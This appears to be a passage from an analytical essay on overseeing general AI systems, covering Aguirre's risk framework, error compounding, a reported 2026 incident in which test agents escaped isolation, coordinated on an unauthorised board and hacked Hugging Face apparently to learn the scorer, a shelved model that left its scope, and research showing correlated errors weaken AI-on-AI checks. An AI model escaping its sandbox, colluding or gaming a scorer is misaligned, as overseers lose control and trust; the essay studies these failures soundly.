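Aguirre accepts that some general systems are manageable. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy (acting without much human input), high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He considers automated auction bidders and small language models among the least troublesome kinds of AI. Each has only one of the three properties, autonomy in the bidder's case and generality in the language model's.

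Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more care. Examples are a self-driving car, a trustworthy but limited personal assistant, and a brilliant adviser that answers questions on any subject but takes no action. Aguirre would make developers strictly liable, even without proof of fault, for harm from systems with all three. Developers could avoid this rule by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee control of it.

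A single answer for all general systems would be misleading. If a system that only gives advice is wrong about a lease, a person can still decide not to sign it, but if an agent signs the lease, the overseer finds out afterwards. Both could run on the same model with the same breadth, so the difference in how hard they are to oversee comes from autonomy.

The weak point is that developers can't easily separate the three properties. Aguirre acknowledges that increasing one a lot tends to increase the others, and that people can turn language models into agents by adding software around them. A law that treated a model as passive because its developer sold it as an adviser would not cover a customer who later connected it to a bank account. Whether a system is autonomous depends on its permissions and the software around it, so someone has to check both wherever people use the system.

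### What narrow parts give up

Dividing work among narrow services moves some of the difficulty of oversight to the connections between them. A hundred services can follow one another in 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 ordered sets of three, even without repeats. Testing each service alone covers none of these. For example, one service might summarise contracts correctly but leave out payment conditions, as summaries usually do. Another might correctly pay any invoice that matches a summary. Together they could pay a builder for unfinished work, even though each met its specification.

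Errors also accumulate. Aguirre observes that a task of twenty steps succeeds only about half the time if each step is 97% reliable (54% if failures are independent). But the handoffs between services are good places to check the work, whereas someone overseeing a single agent may see only the finished result. If a check after every step catches and corrects two thirds of the errors, the error rate falls to 1% per step and 82% of tasks succeed.

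Aguirre favours composite systems for this reason. The components would communicate in ways people could follow, and only the whole would be both very general and very capable. This preserves the benefit only if people do follow the messages, and if the messages stay readable even when the components could work faster with unreadable ones.

General systems are also better at understanding what people want. Suppose a company tells a narrow program to cut its storage bill by deleting files that nobody has opened for a year. The program will delete the backups, because nobody opens backups until something goes wrong. A general system could work out, without a written exception, that the company wants to keep them. McCarthy's axioms could not handle this kind of common-sense problem. Aguirre agrees that current language models have enough common sense to avoid foolish moral mistakes.

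A system can understand an instruction and still not act on it. Aguirre divides the problem of making AI do what people want into understanding their wishes, acting on them consistently, and caring about them rather than just appearing to. Generality clearly helps with understanding. But a system that understands the company's wishes perfectly could still delete the backups if its training had rewarded only lower bills, and it would be better than the narrow program at justifying the deletion.

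### Agents outside their scope in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

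A program that only plays Go could not have found an outside company that might reveal something about a test, coordinated with hundreds of other agents or broken into a network. These actions require many different skills, so the agents' broad abilities gave them more ways to leave the test.

However, other causes were at least as important. The agents' isolation failed. They might still have tried to get out if the barrier had worked, but they would not have reached Hugging Face. They could also act without a person approving each step. Their interest in the scorer suggests that training had taught them to pursue high scores, though METR's finding about their apparent motive does not establish how they acquired it. Their assigned task also involved hacking, so hacking was a much smaller departure for them than it would have been for an agent editing a spreadsheet. Narrow software can escape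 too. Computer worms do little except copy themselves, and they have often spread far beyond their makers' targets.

The incident also shows that an overseer may be able to predict little about any one agent. About 58% of the agents took part. A forecaster who knew in advance that an attack would happen and how many agents would join, but not what distinguished those that joined, could only have given each agent about a 58% chance of joining.

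In the other case, from September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. This is stronger evidence about the model itself, since OpenAI judged the problem serious enough to hold back a product. But the report gives no failure rate and does not separate the effect of the model's breadth from the effects of its training and its freedom to act.

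Both systems needed an authorised scope because they were general. A system that only reads postcodes doesn't have to be told to leave the payroll alone. People set a general agent's scope through instructions and permissions, but the agent may break an instruction, and a permission may allow more than anyone intended. Neither incident shows how much breadth adds to the danger. To measure that, researchers would have to give narrower and broader models the same tools, permissions and isolation, and compare how often each went outside its task.

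### Using AI to check AI

People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, and they miss many errors in the answers they do read. Developers therefore use AI models to check other models. This works best if the checker and the system it checks make different mistakes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. It modifies error consistency, which counts two different wrong answers as agreement. The new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the same formula for κ but compares the answers themselves and accounts for each model's confidence in each option. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same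 accuracies would reach if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and always answer with full confidence. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of questions. Suppose instead that both are right on 68% and give the same wrong answer on another 5%, so they agree on 73%. Their κ is then about 0.22. If one model checks the other by approving any answer that matches its own, it approves 25% of the other's errors. An unrelated checker with the same accuracy would approve about 7%.

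Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

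The most worrying result is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The pattern held in all fourteen subjects of one benchmark and in most tasks of the other. It was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training.

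The evidence for this trend has some limits. The questions were multiple choice, the models date from early 2025 or before, and an alternative measure of similarity was noisy and showed no clear trend. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute, because when a benchmark marks a correct answer as wrong, the strongest models will tend to agree on that answer and appear to share an error. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend.

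Drexler had suggested that AI systems could check one another and argued that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. But two checkers with the same blind spot will both approve the same bad answer even if they have never communicated. Using checkers from separate developers is not a sufficient safeguard, since Goel and colleagues found the trend between models from different developers.

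Differences between models can also be useful in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, and they gained most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had overlapped least. Some of that pattern came from differences in accuracy, and the researchers had dropped three weak models whose answers made the stronger models worse on some tasks.

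An overseer can get checks that are more independent by using methods that work differently from language models. A calculator won't repeat a chatbot's mistake about percentages, and a rule that blocks payments above £500 applies however persuasive the request is. Such checks are narrow, so they work only where someone has anticipated the problem. AI checkers can cover more of the other cases, but an overseer shouldn't count three similar models as three independent checks, because they may make the same mistakes. Reading a model's written reasoning may also help where that text reflects what drives its answers.

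### Restricting use and predicting failure

A company can restrict what a general system does without removing what it knows. An insurer could use a general model only for household claims, let it read policies and draft replies, and give it no way to make payments. The model could still understand a confused letter from a customer. Aguirre suggests building some specialisation into training, for example by using half the computing power for general knowledge and half for a narrow range of tasks.

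Removing a model's means of acting is more reliable than telling the model not to use it. An instruction not to make payments works only if the model obeys. A model without access to the payment system would have to get around the barrier to make one, which is harder but, as Hugging Face discovered, not always impossible. Aguirre would require guarantees for autonomous systems, each with a probability and a reason to believe it. For short programs and simple properties, the reason can be a mathematical proof. Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so proofs are more promising for the software that surrounds it.

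The insurer should also make the system decline work outside its validity envelope, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines formally as the largest set of cases for which

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \omega \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat{p}, V)\big] \le \sigma$$

Here ω is the required success rate and σ is the largest acceptable average forecasting penalty. Suppose the insurer's tests give these results:

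| Type of claim | Share of claims | Handled correctly | Brier score of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken windows | 60% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Burst pipes | 35% | 94% | 0.05 |
| Injuries to visitors | 5% | 60% | 0.24 |

If the insurer requires 94% success and a Brier score of at most 0.05, the envelope includes every claim, because the overall figures are 94.7% and about 0.04. But the system gets two in five injury claims wrong, which doesn't show in the overall averages. The insurer should apply both limits to each type of claim separately. Injury claims would then go to a person, as would pipe claims if their success rate fell below 94%.

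If the system declines too often, staff may paste the claims into an unrestricted chatbot, where nobody oversees the result. An assessor that predicted failure for each claim would let the insurer use the system for straightforward injury claims and have it decline only the doubtful ones. This would be useful only if the assessor had learnt from enough injury claims to tell the two apart.

The same approach can apply to conduct. Before releasing an agent, a developer can run it on realistic tasks and count how often it leaves its authorised scope, as OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Such tests are good at finding common failures but can miss rare ones. Even if the tests matched real use perfectly, 3,000 runs without a departure would be compatible with a departure rate of 0.1%, which is a thousand departures a day if the agent runs a million times a day. Developers therefore also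 need to limit what the agent can reach, so that the departures the tests missed do less harm.
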